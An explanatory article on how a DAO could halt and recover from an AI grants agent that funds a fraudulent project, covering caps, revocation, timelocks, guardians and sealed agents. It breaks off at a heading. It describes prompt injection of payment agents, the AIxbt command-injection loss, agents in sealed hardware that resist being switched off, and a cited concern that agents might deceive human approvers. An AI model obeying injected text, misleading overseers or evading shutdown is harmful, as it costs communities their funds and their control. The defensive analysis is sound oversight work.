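# How a community could correct course after an AI agent funds a fraudulent project

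## How an AI agent comes to spend a community's money

A decentralised autonomous organisation, or DAO, is a group that holds and spends shared funds through programs on a blockchain, usually by its members' votes. DAOs run lending services and exchanges and give grants to software projects, and one manages an AI artist. Some are testing AI agents that judge grant proposals, vote on them or pay out the grants. One of these agents will probably fund a fraudulent project eventually. The community might then stop the agent, block or reclaim the payment, ask someone to freeze the money, try to reverse the transfer, hear an appeal, go to court, or share the loss among its members.

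There seems to be no well-documented case yet of an AI agent funding a fraudulent project with a community's money. The nearest evidence comes from hacks, disputed grants and agents that made mistakes, each of which differs slightly from this case. Nobody agrees to the payment in a hack, whereas disputed grants are approved by people whom members can ask for their reasons. When an agent gets an amount wrong, there may be no deceit.

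### The treasury, the vote and the payment

A blockchain is a ledger of who owns what, and many computers keep identical copies of it. The operators of those computers agree on which new transactions to add, and they add them in batches called blocks, each referring to the previous one. Each account on the ledger has an address, and whoever holds its private key, a long secret number, can sign transactions that move the account's assets.

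A smart contract is a program stored on the blockchain that holds assets and moves them when its conditions are met. A DAO's treasury, the assets its members own in common, is normally held in one. The contract releases money on any instruction that satisfies its rules. These may require a passed vote, signatures from a set number of keyholders, such as 9 of 12 (an account of this type is called a multisig), or just the signature of one address that the members have authorised to spend up to some limit. An AI agent can hold the key to such an address, just as a person can.

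*Crypto's most controversial governance idea is making a comeback* (Weiss, 2026) compares DAO members to shareholders, because a member's voting power usually depends on how many of the DAO's tokens they own. *DAO-AI* (Capponi, Gliozzo and colleagues, 2025) describes how a proposal usually proceeds. A member submits it, the community debates it on a forum, and token holders then vote, often on Snapshot, a website that records votes off the blockchain. If turnout and support both reach the required levels, smart contracts carry out the decision, though some DAOs first allow a grace period in which members can appeal or leave.

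In practice most members don't vote. Capponi and colleagues cite turnout that often falls well below 10% of eligible members, and Jansen and Verdot (2025), in *QOC DAO*, cite analyses in which fewer than ten holders control over half the votes in many DAOs. Weiss reports that in June 2026 a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz wrote that crypto had spent ten years learning that "direct democracy is a bad idea". Much of an agent's appeal is that it will read every proposal when the members won't.

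The payment is a short signed instruction to move a set number of tokens from one address to another. The chain's operators check that the signature is valid, the balance is large enough and the contract's rules permit the transfer, but they do not check what the payment is for. The payer can sometimes replace the instruction by sending another with a higher fee, but only until a block includes it, which usually takes seconds or minutes. After that, the payer cannot cancel it. A cardholder can dispute a charge because banks stand between buyer and seller and can adjust both balances. The ledger has no such intermediary by default, so moving the money back takes the recipient's key. A few outsiders can sometimes intervene, such as the company that issues a stablecoin (a token meant to hold the value of a currency) or the chain's operators acting together.

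### Advising, voting, paying

A governance agent is an AI system that a DAO has authorised to assess proposals, vote on them or fund them. If the agent only advises, people see its recommendation and then decide. If it votes, it uses voting power that members have delegated to it, and other voters can still outweigh it. If it pays, its signature alone is enough for the contract to release the money.

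Jansen and Verdot's design for a "QOC DAO" climbs most of this ladder in three steps. QOC stands for question, options, criteria. The question is whether to support a project, the options are yes and no, and the DAO fixes its criteria in advance, such as technical feasibility or financial risk. Each criterion j has a weight w(j) of up to 100, each option k gets a score e(k, j) from 0 to 100 on each criterion, and the option with the highest total wins:

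S(k) = Σ w(j) · e(k, j)

In step one, members supply the scores. In step two, AI agents representing different groups of stakeholders supply them, and members make the final decision. In step three, members have no role, and the agents' total determines the decision. In steps two and three, the agents work from the application documents, earlier proposals, blockchain data and outside sources. The applicant supplies the application documents, and the formula has no term for whether they are true. Because the total is a weighted sum, a high score for "benefit to the ecosystem" can offset a poor one on risk.

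Jansen and Verdot tried the method on 102 past votes of an organisation called PowerDAO, using three OpenAI models. PowerDAO had accepted 70 of the proposals and rejected 32.

| Model | Approved, though the DAO had rejected | Rejected, though the DAO had accepted | Agreement with the DAO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4-mini | 20 of 32 | 14 of 70 | 66.7% |
| GPT-5-mini | 8 of 32 | 38 of 70 | 54.9% |
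| GPT-5 | 3 of 32 | 46 of 70 | 51.9% |

GPT-5, the strongest of the three models, agreed with PowerDAO least, mostly because it rejected so many proposals. Jansen and Verdot give a wrong approval ten times the weight of a wrong rejection, and by that measure GPT-5 has the lowest weighted error. They chose the factor of ten themselves, but GPT-5 has the lowest weighted error at any ratio above about two. This is mildly good news for a community whose main fear is funding a fraud. Still, rejection by PowerDAO is only a rough sign of a bad project, since a DAO may turn down honest applicants for many reasons. The models also date from 2025, and nothing in the test shows that anyone wrote any of the 102 proposals to fool a machine.

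Capponi and colleagues ran a much larger simulation, in which an agent built on the small model gpt-4o-mini judged 3,383 past proposals from eight DAOs, including Aave, Uniswap and Arbitrum. For each proposal, the agent received the text, the forum discussion, the running vote tally and market data, then chose an option and wrote a justification. Its choice matched the final outcome 92.5% of the time, compared with 76.6% for the average human voter who had voted at least five times. It still matched 91.7% in a second run without the discussion or the tallies, so it wasn't simply copying the running tally.

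That match rate is less impressive than it sounds because the winning option held 94% of the voting power on average, so most of these votes were never in doubt. On the 156 proposals where the winner had 60% or less, the match fell to 54.2%. More importantly, the match rate measured agreement with the voters, so an agent that approved a fraud would have been counted as correct if the voters had approved it too. Only 470 of the proposals asked for funding. Capponi and colleagues also checked whether the DAO's token price rose after decisions the agent backed. For most types of proposal, the chance of that was close to even, about the same as for decisions the humans had made. The study is therefore decent evidence that an agent can stand in for a typical voter, but it provides almost no evidence on whether an agent can detect fraud.

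### What communities have actually switched on

NEAR, a blockchain whose token holders govern it through a body called House of Stake, has published one of the more detailed plans for moving up the scale. NEAR Foundation's *AI Governance Product Roadmap* set out three products. By the end of 2025, a dashboard would screen proposals against a few basic criteria, which the team meant to improve and expand over time. In the first quarter of 2026, a delegate agent would vote based on those evaluations, and in the second quarter, a manager agent would add and remove committee members. An early test version of the dashboard did come out. In the replies to the roadmap, one group of readers said it was too early to trust an agent with much voting power and asked for a cap. Jack Laing, who wrote the roadmap, was also cautious. He wrote under NEAR Foundation's *[Draft] AI Governance Product Roadmap*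 that he expected it would be years before AI delegates held most of the votes, "if ever".

The voting agent is hard to find in later sources. The plan that House of Stake published for April to December 2026 contains no AI delegate. It even pauses the formal role of the human "endorsed delegates", because only 56 of the 425 addresses that had locked tokens to vote had delegated to one. In November 2026 the body voted to cut the rate at which NEAR issues new tokens. The Block's *NEAR governance approves proposal to cut token issuance ceiling to 1.6%* (2026) describes a ballot of token holders, a review by a Security Council (a small group with special powers to check or act) and a 90-day grace period, but does not mention an agent. House of Stake belongs at the advising end, because its voting agent was planned but is apparently not in service.

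Gitcoin, which runs funding rounds for open-source software, has gone further with much smaller sums. In its 2025 experiment DeepGov, the organisers built three "AI politicians" with rival values, called Grant the Gitcoin Communist, Luna the Open Source Capitalist and Panda the Regenerator. They based the agents' principles on a survey of the community. Each agent read every application in the round and proposed its own split of the money, and the members then elected one agent to manage a $25,000 matching pool. This doesn't fit neatly on the scale. Members chose among agents rather than projects, so they accepted the winner's judgement of each application along with the winner. But all three agents had published their reviews and allocations before the vote, so a suspicious member could have checked them.

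Gitcoin's later Deep Funding round has $350,000 to distribute. A machine-learning model that had won an earlier contest picked 80 software repositories out of 201 candidates. The organisers removed some of these, added 44 from a trial run plus their own, and ended with 98. Traders, many of them running AI models, then bet on how expert judges would rate each repository, and the market prices set each repository's share of the money. The traders profit or lose according to the judges' ratings, and a committee of three decides which ratings count. The shares become final only when the next Gitcoin round closes. An applicant with an invented team would have to get past the organisers, traders and judges. The candidates are also existing public code, which is harder to make up than a plan.

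How common is any of this? Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Web3 × AI Agents*, whose data now run to 1 September 2026, went through 855 blockchain projects that describe themselves as AI-related. Of the 750 with a usable description, 91 mentioned governance, voting or DAOs, and 44 did so in a sentence that also named an agent. On reading those 44, Shen and colleagues found that 23 merely gave token holders a vote and 11 were about rules for controlling agents. Ten described agents that take part in governance themselves. Leaving out one large general-purpose blockchain, the tokens of those projects were worth $50.0 million out of $15.46 billion for the whole group, about a third of one percent. (This is the market value of the projects' tokens. The money their agents control could be far less.)

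The count relies on projects' own descriptions and leaves out projects without a token, so it might miss a DAO that had quietly given a grants agent a spending key. Still, it fits the individual cases. Shen and colleagues also looked for agents that check, after a vote, whether the money went where the proposal had promised, and found no project that reported running one.

Some AI agents make payments on their own, mostly for tiny purchases. Shen and colleagues counted 432,913 payments on one blockchain made through x402, a system that lets software pay for online services in stablecoins. The payments totaled $130,171, and the median was about a tenth of a cent. Newer types of account let an owner give an agent limited permission to spend and revoke it later, so a community can at least build a cap into the agent's account before handing over any money.

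### Lobstar Wilde

The best-known mistaken payment came from an agent with no such cap. In February 2026 Nik Pash, a developer at OpenAI, gave an AI agent called Lobstar Wilde a wallet with about $50,000 in SOL, the currency of the Solana blockchain, and the goal of trading it up to $1 million. A stranger created a joke token in the agent's name and gave the agent 5% of the supply. On 22 February a user on X wrote that his uncle had tetanus and asked for 4 SOL, about $320, for treatment. The agent sent him all of its joke tokens.

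According to ChainCatcher, the agent sent 52,439,283 tokens when about 52,439 would have matched the request. One explanation from outsiders was that the amount was off by three decimal places. In *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*, Pash (pashpashpash) wrote that a restart had wiped the agent's record of tokens it had been given. In this account, the agent bought about $300 worth of the token to give away, checked its balance only after the purchase, and sent everything in the wallet. Pash's version fits better, because the transfer emptied the wallet, and a decimal error would have done that only by coincidence.

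Reports of the loss range from $250,000 to $450,000. The agent's own post, which ForkLog reproduces, put it at a quarter of a million dollars, and Sikder (2026), in *AI Crypto Bot "Accidentally" Drops 52 Million Memecoin, Flooding an X Wallet*, used the same value. Whale Alert's *AI trading bot Lobstar Wilde accidentally sent ~53M LOBSTAR* (2026) gives $441,788. The number of tokens is the same in each case, so the difference must come from the price, which works out to about 0.48 cents a token for the lower figure and 0.84 cents for the higher. Both prices fall within the rise COIN360 reports, from 0.38 to 1.1 cents as the story spread. The recipient sold part of the tokens for only about $40,000, in a market too thin to absorb them all at the quoted price.

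Sikder found no sign that anyone had reversed the transfer. The agent sent the wrong amount, and nobody has established fraud. Pash calls the story about the uncle made up, but even if it was, the lie accounts for only $320 of the loss. The rest came from the agent's faulty record of its own wallet. Edge & Node's *the 450000 lesson no one asked for* notes that the published post-mortem ruled out a deliberate prompt injection, meaning text written to hijack a model's instructions, and the OECD's *AI Trading Bot Accidentally Transfers Entire Crypto Holdings Due to Misinterpretation* treats the event as a malfunction. The money also came from one developer's wallet, not a DAO's. The case does show that an agent with a key can empty an account in a single valid transaction, with nobody in a position to check whether the transfer is a mistake.

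### Theft and deceit

In a hack, someone steals a key or exploits a flaw in a contract to move money without the approval of anyone with authority. When an agent funds a fraudulent project, each step is valid. The members authorised the agent, the agent approved a sum within its limit, and the contract checked the signature and paid, but the agent relied on false information. Bankers call the equivalent among their customers authorised push payment fraud, in which a customer is tricked into sending the money.

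The difference between a hack and a fraudulent grant affects nearly every remedy. Members tend to notice a hack because a balance drops when it should not have. A fraudulent grant looks like any other grant until the project fails to deliver, and plenty of honest projects also fail to deliver. This produces a detection lag, the time between the agent's approval and the community's discovery of the fraud. During the lag, the recipient can move the money without attracting attention. Afterwards, the recipient can truthfully say that they applied for a grant and got one, so anyone outside the DAO whom the members ask for help will want proof of deceit before acting.

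After a hack, developers can usually identify and replace the stolen key or faulty line of code. An agent that was deceived may have no such fault. It applied its criteria to a convincing lie, and it will do so again for the next applicant who works out what those criteria reward.

Prompt injection, in which an applicant hides an instruction in a proposal and the agent obeys it, closely resembles a hack of the agent. The payment still looks authorised, because it was signed with the right key and was for a permitted sum, so the community faces much the same difficulties in getting the money back as it would with any other authorised payment.

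### The example: $600,000 and 45 days

An invented case makes the remedies easier to compare. A DAO has a treasury of $20 million, and its members have authorised an agent to make grants of up to $600,000 without a vote. A project with a made-up team and copied code applies for the full $600,000, which is 3% of the treasury. The agent approves the grant in stablecoins on day 0, and the community discovers the fraud on day 45.

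The money passes through five stages.

| Stage | What happens | Where the $600,000 is |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Approval | The agent accepts the application and signs the grant | In the treasury |
| Waiting period | A timelock, a contract that makes an approved action wait a fixed time, holds the payment back; some DAOs have none | In the treasury |
| Payment | The treasury contract sends the stablecoins to the address the applicants gave | At one address, in tokens that the issuing company may be able to block |
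| Conversion | The applicants swap the stablecoins for an asset that no company issues, such as ether | At one or a few addresses, in tokens without an issuer to call |
| Dispersal | The applicants split the money among many addresses, other blockchains and exchanges | In many places, some of them in the hands of people who know nothing of the fraud |

The DAO decides how long the first two stages last. After that, the recipient controls the pace and needs very little time. A small market limited how much of Lobstar Wilde's joke token could be sold quickly, but a recipient can sell $600,000 of a large stablecoin with almost no effect on its price.

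The payment records that Shen and colleagues studied show how fast money can be dispersed. On 4 December 2025, $9,997 entered the x402 system, and successive holders halved it to $4,999, then $2,499, then $1,250, passing on at least 95% of what they received. There were 2,544 payments that day. Shen and colleagues interpret this as money going round in circles to inflate the volume and do not suggest that anyone had stolen it, but a script could disperse stolen money in the same way.

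In the example, nobody knows something is wrong until 45 days after the agent's approval, which is long compared with all of this. House of Stake's standard procedure, which it considers slow, can take more than 30 days from submission to execution. Even a full 30-day wait after the approval would have ended 15 days too early. By the time a member of the invented DAO recognises the copied code, the $600,000 has probably been through all five stages. The agent is still reading applications and can still sign for $600,000 at a time.

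## Stopping the agent from approving anything more

On day 45 the members can't do much about the $600,000 on their own, but they can make sure the agent doesn't approve another fraud. How easy that is depends on where they put the grants budget before the agent started work. *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (Algithami, 2026) describes a private key as a bearer asset, which nobody can revoke the way an employer revokes a password. If the members had sent the budget to an address whose key only the agent held, they would have nothing to cancel. In the example, the money stayed in the treasury contract, which lists the agent's address as one that may spend. The members can delete that entry, after which the agent still has its key but can't use it to move the treasury's money.

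### The switches, from narrow to broad

A DAO usually has several ways to stop an agent, but each leaves something running. One common example is a payment stream, a contract that gradually pays a recipient from money the DAO has already deposited. The times below assume that keyholders are awake and reachable.

| Switch | Who can use it | How long it takes | What carries on |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
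| Cancel one spending allowance, a permission to draw a set amount of one token | The treasury's keyholders, or a vote | Minutes to hours; days by vote | Allowances in other tokens |
| Let a temporary key expire | Nobody has to act | Whatever time the key has left | Queued payments and streams |
| Remove the agent's role in the treasury contract | Whoever administers the contract, often a multisig or a vote | Minutes to hours; days by vote | Streams, and usually queued payments |
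| Withdraw the votes delegated to the agent | Each member, for their own tokens | One transaction per member | Votes already under way, and other members' delegations |
| Pause the treasury | A guardian or security council, or a vote | Roughly 30 to 90 minutes; days by vote | Streams that hold their own money |
| Turn off the hosted model | The agent's operator, or the company hosting the model | Minutes | The agent's key and role, queued payments, streams, and other agents on the same model |

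Withdrawing delegated votes from the agent may not stop it from using them in a ballot already under way. At Compound, a lending service governed by its token holders, a new proposal waits two days, the contract records everyone's voting weight, and voting then runs for three days. If a member withdraws their delegation on the second day of voting, the agent's voting weight on that proposal stays the same. An agent with enough delegated votes could also vote on its own removal, unless the rules exclude it.

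Most people would probably try turning off the model first, but that alone is a weak stop. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto (2026)* notes that a wallet doesn't make an agent independent, since its operators can still shut down the model or the servers. But the treasury still lists the agent's address, so the agent can spend again as soon as someone restarts it. Hu, Liu and Rong (2025) point out in *Trustless Autonomy* that the company hosting the model can also halt the agent by banning the account or retiring the model. That could also halt every other agent the DAO runs on the same model, at a time the DAO did not choose.

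Turning off one agent leaves its copies running. NEAR Foundation planned a single AI delegate that others could copy and adapt. If a DAO runs three such copies with similar criteria, a fraudulent application that one approved has a fair chance of getting past the other two, so the DAO should stop all three until someone knows what went wrong. The safest order is probably to remove the agents' roles, save their memory and logs, and only then turn off the models.

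### Caps

Only a temporary key and a spending cap limit the agent before anyone notices a problem. A 30-day key, for example, won't do much about a fraud that stays hidden for 45 days unless someone checks the agent's work before renewing the key.

A cap on each grant does not limit the total. If applicants kept fooling the agent, it could make 33 grants of $600,000 before day 45 and spend $19.8 million of the $20 million. If the contract also limited spending to $600,000 in any 30 days, the agent could lose at most $1.2 million by day 45, with one grant on day 0 and another on day 30. It could not make a third until day 60, which would leave 15 days to stop it, enough even for a week-long vote. The drawback is that the agent could fund only one project of that size every 30 days, even if it found another good one.

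*Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts* (Marino and Juels, 2025) recommends research into spending limits, wallets that also need a human signature, and kill switches for contracts. One of its examples is AIxbt, an agent that sent an attacker about $100,000 in ether after a command injection attack. A spending limit reduces a loss like that without anyone having to work out why the agent is making the payment.

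The tools are still new. *Toward Web 4.0* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that only 2 of 13 Ethereum standards written specifically for agents had reached final form, although developers often use standards that are still drafts. A DAO would be wise to test its caps and revocation controls on a small sum first.

### Compound's nine days

Compound's experience in 2021 is the clearest case of a community that could see money leaving but had no way to shut off the payments. The cause was a software bug rather than fraud, but members faced the same immediate problem of a component that kept paying out.

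On 29 September, an upgrade called Proposal 62 changed the contract that paid users rewards in COMP, Compound's own token. According to Tally, several community members had vetted the proposal, and it passed with no votes against. But it contained a bug that let some users claim far too much. In a statement quoted by BeInCrypto, Compound's founder, Robert Leshner, said there were no "admin controls or community tools" to disable the payments, and that any change needed a seven-day governance process. He put the worst case at 280,000 COMP, then worth about $84 million.

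Compound's own digest (2021) gives the rest of the timeline. Within hours of the discovery, a member submitted Proposal 63 to switch off the rewards temporarily. It passed by 1,045,810 votes to 162,221, but the member cancelled it on 6 October because it would have made claims fail and broken other services that relied on them. Proposal 64, which fixed the bug without blocking claims, took effect on 8 October, nine days after the faulty upgrade.

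During the wait, somebody used a public function to refill the faulty contract from Compound's reserve. Crypto News Australia's *DeFi Protocol Compound Finance Looks to Restore Confidence by Passing Repair Bug* put the refill at $68.8 million. By 14 October users had returned 163,000 COMP, about 200,000 were still outstanding, and 130,000 had never left the contract. The total, about 493,000, was far more than Leshner's worst case of 280,000, which was only the contract's balance at the time. A DAO that limits its agent's account to a small balance needs to check who can refill it and whether refills are automatic.

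Blockworks explained that Compound's developers wanted the delay to stop anyone from rushing malicious code through. But Compound applied the same delay to removing a power as to adding one. A DAO can instead make it slow to give an agent spending power and quick to take it away. An instant switch would still have broken the same outside services as Proposal 63, but Compound's members could have chosen whether to use it on the first day.

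### A guardian who can only pause

Many DAOs can act quickly because they have a guardian, a person or small group who can pause a contract but can't spend from it or change its rules. *Legitimate Overrides in Decentralized Protocols* (Elem and Talmon, 2026) compared 52 emergency interventions. Fixed sets of keyholders contained the problem in a median of about 30 minutes. Councils with delegated emergency powers took 60 to 90 minutes, and votes took days to weeks.

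In October 2024, for instance, attackers began draining the lending service Radiant Capital. Its council paused the service on three blockchains in just under two hours, but the more precise repair, removing the compromised signers, took more than six. By then the attackers had taken about $50 million.

Elem and Talmon measure from the first credible alert, so their times exclude the time it took to detect the problem. They mostly studied technical attacks, and they classed "rug pulls", in which a project's team disappears with the money, as cases where emergency powers could not help. That is fair for money that has already gone, but it isn't a reason against using a guardian to prevent the next payment.

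They write the expected cost of an emergency power as

Expected cost = C + Σ P(h) · (T · D(h) + B)

where C is the standing cost of having someone who can intervene, P(h) is the chance of an incident of type h, T is the time to contain it, D(h) is the damage per unit of time, and B is the disruption the intervention causes. In the example, a guardian might cut T from seven days to an hour. With the 30-day cap, that saves nothing, because the agent couldn't make another large grant before day 60 anyway. Without the cap, it could save millions. The week of the vote may also be the most dangerous week, because the forum post asking members to stop the agent tells every other fraudster that the agent can be fooled.

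A false alarm mostly hurts honest people. If the guardian pauses the whole treasury, grantees who have done their work may miss a payment and be unable to pay their staff. If the guardian suspends only the agent's role, new applicants have to wait, but existing grantees may notice nothing. So it makes sense for the guardian to suspend only the agent's role when a bad grant is suspected, and to pause the whole treasury only when a theft is in progress. False alarms will then do so little harm that the guardian doesn't need proof of fraud before acting.

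A guardian could abuse even this power, for instance by suspending payments to pressure members or punish a rival. To limit this risk, each pause could lapse after, say, ten days unless members vote to extend it, which leaves time for a Compound-style vote. Elem and Talmon also recommend that members periodically renew the guardian's mandate.

A pause should expire sooner than the power to impose one. Balancer, an exchange, let its team pause some trading pools only for a fixed period. When an attacker struck in November 2025, that period had ended for the older pools, and the attack succeeded there. The team was still able to pause newer pools with the same type of flaw.

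### MakerDAO's emergency shutdown

MakerDAO (now Sky), which issues the stablecoins DAI and USDS, once had a much broader switch called the Emergency Shutdown Module (ESM). Holders of MKR, the DAO's voting token, could deposit their tokens into this contract. Once deposits reached a threshold, anyone could shut down the whole system, and users could then claim the assets backing their stablecoins. MakerDAO's *Raise the ESM Minimum Threshold, MKR Vesting* (2022) raised the threshold from 100,000 to 150,000 MKR in May of that year.

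The module let a minority act against a malicious majority, which an ordinary vote can't do. To discourage frivolous use, the contract destroyed the deposited tokens whether or not the shutdown went ahead. *Setting the Emergency Shutdown Module (ESM) Threshold* adds that delegates could not deposit tokens delegated to them. The owners had to deposit those tokens themselves, so reaching the threshold could take a long time in a DAO where most members don't vote.

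The shutdown module also could not control three of the DAO's contracts, and MakerDAO's *Emergency Spell for Emergency Shutdown Governance Vulnerability* (2023) records that the DAO held an emergency vote in March 2023 to give it authority over them. A treasury could easily have the same fault if its developers add a new contract and forget to connect it to the pause.

Sky disabled the module in May 2025 by setting its threshold to infinity (Sky, 2025). Elem and Talmon attribute its retirement to the risk of malicious use and the enormous effort of unwinding the system, and they found no major protocol that had carried out a full shutdown by vote during a crisis. Sky now has an Emergency Response Group and a set of prepared emergency actions, most of which halt a single function. Halting a single function is closer to what a DAO with a misled agent needs, because shutting down an entire organisation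 over a grant worth 3% of its treasury would do more harm than the fraud.

In 2025, an emergency proposal at Sky quickly changed the terms on which MKR holders could borrow, and the speed of the change caused a dispute. Blockworks' *Emergency Sky proposal sparks governance debate* reports that supporters said the proposal protected the protocol, while critics suspected the founder, Rune Christensen, of consolidating control. A guardian limited to pausing could not have changed the loan terms.

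### Agents that hold their own keys

Some developers build agents that nobody is supposed to be able to stop. They run the agent in a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a processor whose contents even the machine's owner can't read or alter. The agent's private key stays inside. The hardware can also prove that the agent is running the published code.

Hu and colleagues interviewed 13 people with experience of such agents and studied ten public talks. The main argument for sealing an agent is that it prevents people from misusing their access. An operator who holds the key to a grants budget could steal all of it, which would be far worse than funding one fake project. One developer said that users trust these agents because their keys are "held by agents, not humans", so insiders can't sell off the assets. Another said that without sealing, depositors can't know whether someone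 has hijacked the agent. These are serious arguments, though they come largely from people who build or invest in the technology.

The case against sealed hardware is that the model inside it makes the same mistakes as any other model. If the agent falls for a fraud, the hardware that protects it from thieves also prevents members from intervening. Hu and colleagues list the kill switch for these agents as "No by Default". Marino and Juels add that contracts an agent has deployed may keep running after the agent itself has stopped. They also worry that nobody may be able to identify a harmful agent, but this is less of a problem for a DAO, which knows the address it authorised.

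A builder can include an off switch from the start. Hu and Rong (2026) write in *Sovereign Agents* that even the people who deploy agents on Spore.fun, an experimental platform, can't terminate them unilaterally. Yet a developer told Hu and colleagues that the platform's servers stop running an agent if its market value falls for two weeks. Both can be true, because the rule takes effect without anyone deciding to apply it. A rule like that wouldn't do much to stop an agent from approving bad grants, since funding one fake project might barely move its token's price.

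Hu and colleagues argue that a kill switch defeats the purpose of a sealed agent by leaving a human in central control. Their argument is convincing if the operator holds the switch, but much less so if the members do, because the money is theirs. A DAO can seal the agent, keep the funds in its own treasury contract, and give the agent a spending role that members can remove. The operator then can't take the money, and the members can still stop the agent from spending it. A hostile majority could misuse that power, but it could usually vote itself the treasury anyway.

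If the members have already moved the money into the agent's own wallet, they have few options. They can try to cut the agent's connections to outside services. One interviewee said most of today's agents "collapse when you cut off data feeds or API access", but an agent that runs an openly available model on rented machines is harder to cut off. Another interviewee said it is very difficult to prove that an agent has shut down for good. Even if the shutdown succeeds, the money stays at an address whose key is sealed inside the hardware, so neither the members nor the fraudsters can reach it.

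*Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) calls agents that pay for their own upkeep a "near-term possibility", but says most agents are still programs that users launch and direct. So for now, most DAOs can avoid this problem by not giving the agent the money.

### Checking the earlier grants

Once the agent has stopped, the members should assume that it may have approved other frauds, because it used the same criteria on every application. They should first review queued payments and active payment streams, where there is still money to save, and then review earlier approvals, going back at least to the last change in the agent's model or instructions.

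Reviewers will also suspect some honest projects. Suppose the agent made 40 other grants, two of them to fraudulent projects. If reviewers catch both but also doubt one in ten of the honest projects, they will have about six suspects, four of them honest. They should therefore ask a suspected project questions before stopping its payments.

To find out why the agent approved the fraud, reviewers need to know what it read, which instructions it had, and what it remembered. The blockchain records the payment but usually none of this. *Agent-to-Agent Finance (2026)* argues that wallet policies, logs and governance procedures have to supplement the ledger. The NEAR Foundation planned to let members inspect its delegate's votes and reasoning, but only as a later upgrade. An agent that makes payments needs such a log from its first day. Even with a log, the reasons a model writes down may not be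 what caused its decision.

Running the fraudulent application through a saved copy of the agent many times can help show how likely the approval was, because a model can give different answers to the same input. If the copy approves it nine times in ten, the problem is in the criteria or the evidence. If it approves only once in ten, the DAO was partly unlucky, but an applicant who could resubmit freely would have about a 65% chance of at least one approval in ten tries. Limiting resubmissions might then help more than rewriting the criteria.

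The repair depends on the cause. If the agent believed invented credentials, someone has to check credentials against a source the applicant doesn't control. If the application contained a hidden instruction, the developers need to keep applicants' text from acting as commands. If the agent's memory is corrupt, restarting the agent with the same memory won't help. Telling the agent that the project was a fraud may not help either. Hu and colleagues explain that such feedback goes into the agent's memory and leaves the underlying model unchanged.

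### Switching it back on

Before restoring the agent's role, members should test it on the application that fooled it, new fraudulent applications, and honest ones. Honest applications are needed because an agent can look safe just by rejecting most applicants, as GPT-5 did in Jansen and Verdot's test.

The agent could return first as an adviser, then with a small monthly spending cap and a human who must also sign each payment. Marino and Juels warn that an agent might deceive people into giving approval without real scrutiny, so the human needs the source documents as well as the agent's summary.

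Members should be slow to trust the agent again. If it makes 30 grants and none turns out to be fraudulent, the true rate of fraud among its approvals could still be close to 10%, at the usual 95% level of confidence. Members can also learn little from the latest of those grants at first, since the fraud in the example took 45 days to come to light. The members, not the guardian, should decide whether to restore the agent's role, and the new permission should end on a fixed date unless they vote to renew it.

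## Blocking an approved payment before it is made

A spending cap limits the total an agent can lose, but any payment under the cap can still go out as soon as the agent signs it. If the treasury contract holds each payment for a few days first, members who spot a fraud in that time can stop the payment without outside help, because the money hasn't left the treasury.

With a timelock, the agent's signature puts the payment in a queue. The queue is public, so anyone can see the amount, the recipient's address and the earliest time the payment can go through. Until then, anyone with the power to cancel the payment can delete it from the queue. If nobody does, the contract releases the money after that time, usually when someone sends the contract a short transaction.

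Some timelocks have no working cancel function. When OpenZeppelin (2023), a security firm, audited one of Compound's contracts, it found that members could see a malicious transaction in the queue but could not stop it without first passing a new proposal to change who controlled the contract. Compound acknowledged the problem but did not fix it.

### Who can cancel

ENS, which provides readable names for blockchain addresses, holds every approved proposal for two days. Its members can vote to cancel a proposal, but a vote takes about a week. ENS DAO noted in 2024 that the cancellation would also have to go through the same voting process as a malicious proposal. Anyone with enough votes to pass the proposal could probably defeat the cancellation too.

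ENS therefore elected a security council. Under the current rules (ENS, 2026), five of its eight members must sign to cancel a waiting transaction. The council can't move money or change a proposal, and it may not cancel one just because its members dislike it. One permitted ground is that the recipient "obtained the right to receive the transfer through fraud", which fits a fake grant application well. The rules do not specify how sure the council must be of the fraud. A low standard of proof seems right for grants, because an honest applicant can apply again if the council cancels their payment by mistake.

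ENS DAO warned that someone who took over the whole council could cancel every transaction, including any that would remove the council. To limit this risk, the council's power expires in July 2028 unless members extend it.

However, a council's power can expire before a new council is approved. The Defiant's *ENS DAO Votes to Seat New Security Council* reports that a renewal failed in June 2026 after ENS's co-founder, Nick Johnson, voted against it. Johnson controlled about half of all delegated votes and objected to the proposed members. ENS approved a new council, with Johnson on it, only days before the old council's power expired on 24 July.

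### Compound's proposal 289

Compound had a two-day timelock in July 2024 but no guardian who could cancel a proposal. In May, a large token holder known as Humpy and a group called the Golden Boys had asked Compound to put 92,000 COMP into an investment vault the group controlled. Members rejected that request and another in mid-July. On 24 July the group asked for 499,000 COMP, about $24 million, and the proposal passed that Sunday with 51.84% of the vote.

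The members had been warned. *Compound Agrees To Distribute 30% Of Reserves To COMP Stakers* (Haig) reports that OpenZeppelin's Michael Lewellen pointed out in May that a new delegate suddenly held 325,333 votes, 81% of the number needed for a quorum. Most of those votes came from five wallets that had got their tokens from the same exchange. *Anatomy and antidote for Compound War* (alextnetto.eth, guiriba.eth and colleagues) reports that Compound was paying OpenZeppelin $4 million a year for security, but the firm only gave warnings and proposed no defence of its own.

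Once proposal 289 passed, another vote could not stop it in time, because a Compound vote takes about five days from submission. A member submitted a defensive proposal within an hour. By the block counts that alextnetto.eth and colleagues give, Compound would have recorded the voting weights for the defensive proposal about three hours before proposal 289 could execute, so Humpy couldn't have used the new tokens in that vote. But the tokens would have left the treasury before the vote ended.

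So Compound negotiated, and on 29 July its head of business development, Bryan Colligan, offered a plan to pay 30% of Compound's existing and future reserves to people who locked up their COMP, provided that Humpy cancelled proposal 289 that day. Otherwise, Compound would go ahead with a proposal to strip the delegate behind 289 of voting power. Humpy cancelled proposal 289. CoinDesk's *COMP Token Rises as Whale Backs Down on Supposed 'Governance Attack'* (2024) adds that Compound's members, rather than Humpy's group, would control the new scheme.

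Humpy denied attacking Compound, and the plan was public from the start, so this was quite unlike a hidden fraud. The members knew about the plan immediately and still had to bargain. It helped them that Humpy owned a great deal of COMP and would have lost money if Compound had collapsed. A DAO dealing with a fake applicant would lack this advantage, because the applicant needn't own any of the DAO's tokens.

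Compound later gave a multisig the power to cancel malicious proposals. That power lapsed on 17 February 2025 and again on 11 September 2025, and both times members proposed renewing it only after it had expired. Compound Foundation's *Extend Proposal Guardian Role for the Community Multisig* (2026) extended it to February 2030. The longer term makes another lapse less likely, but members will go longer without having to decide whether they still trust the signers.

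### How many frauds a delay catches

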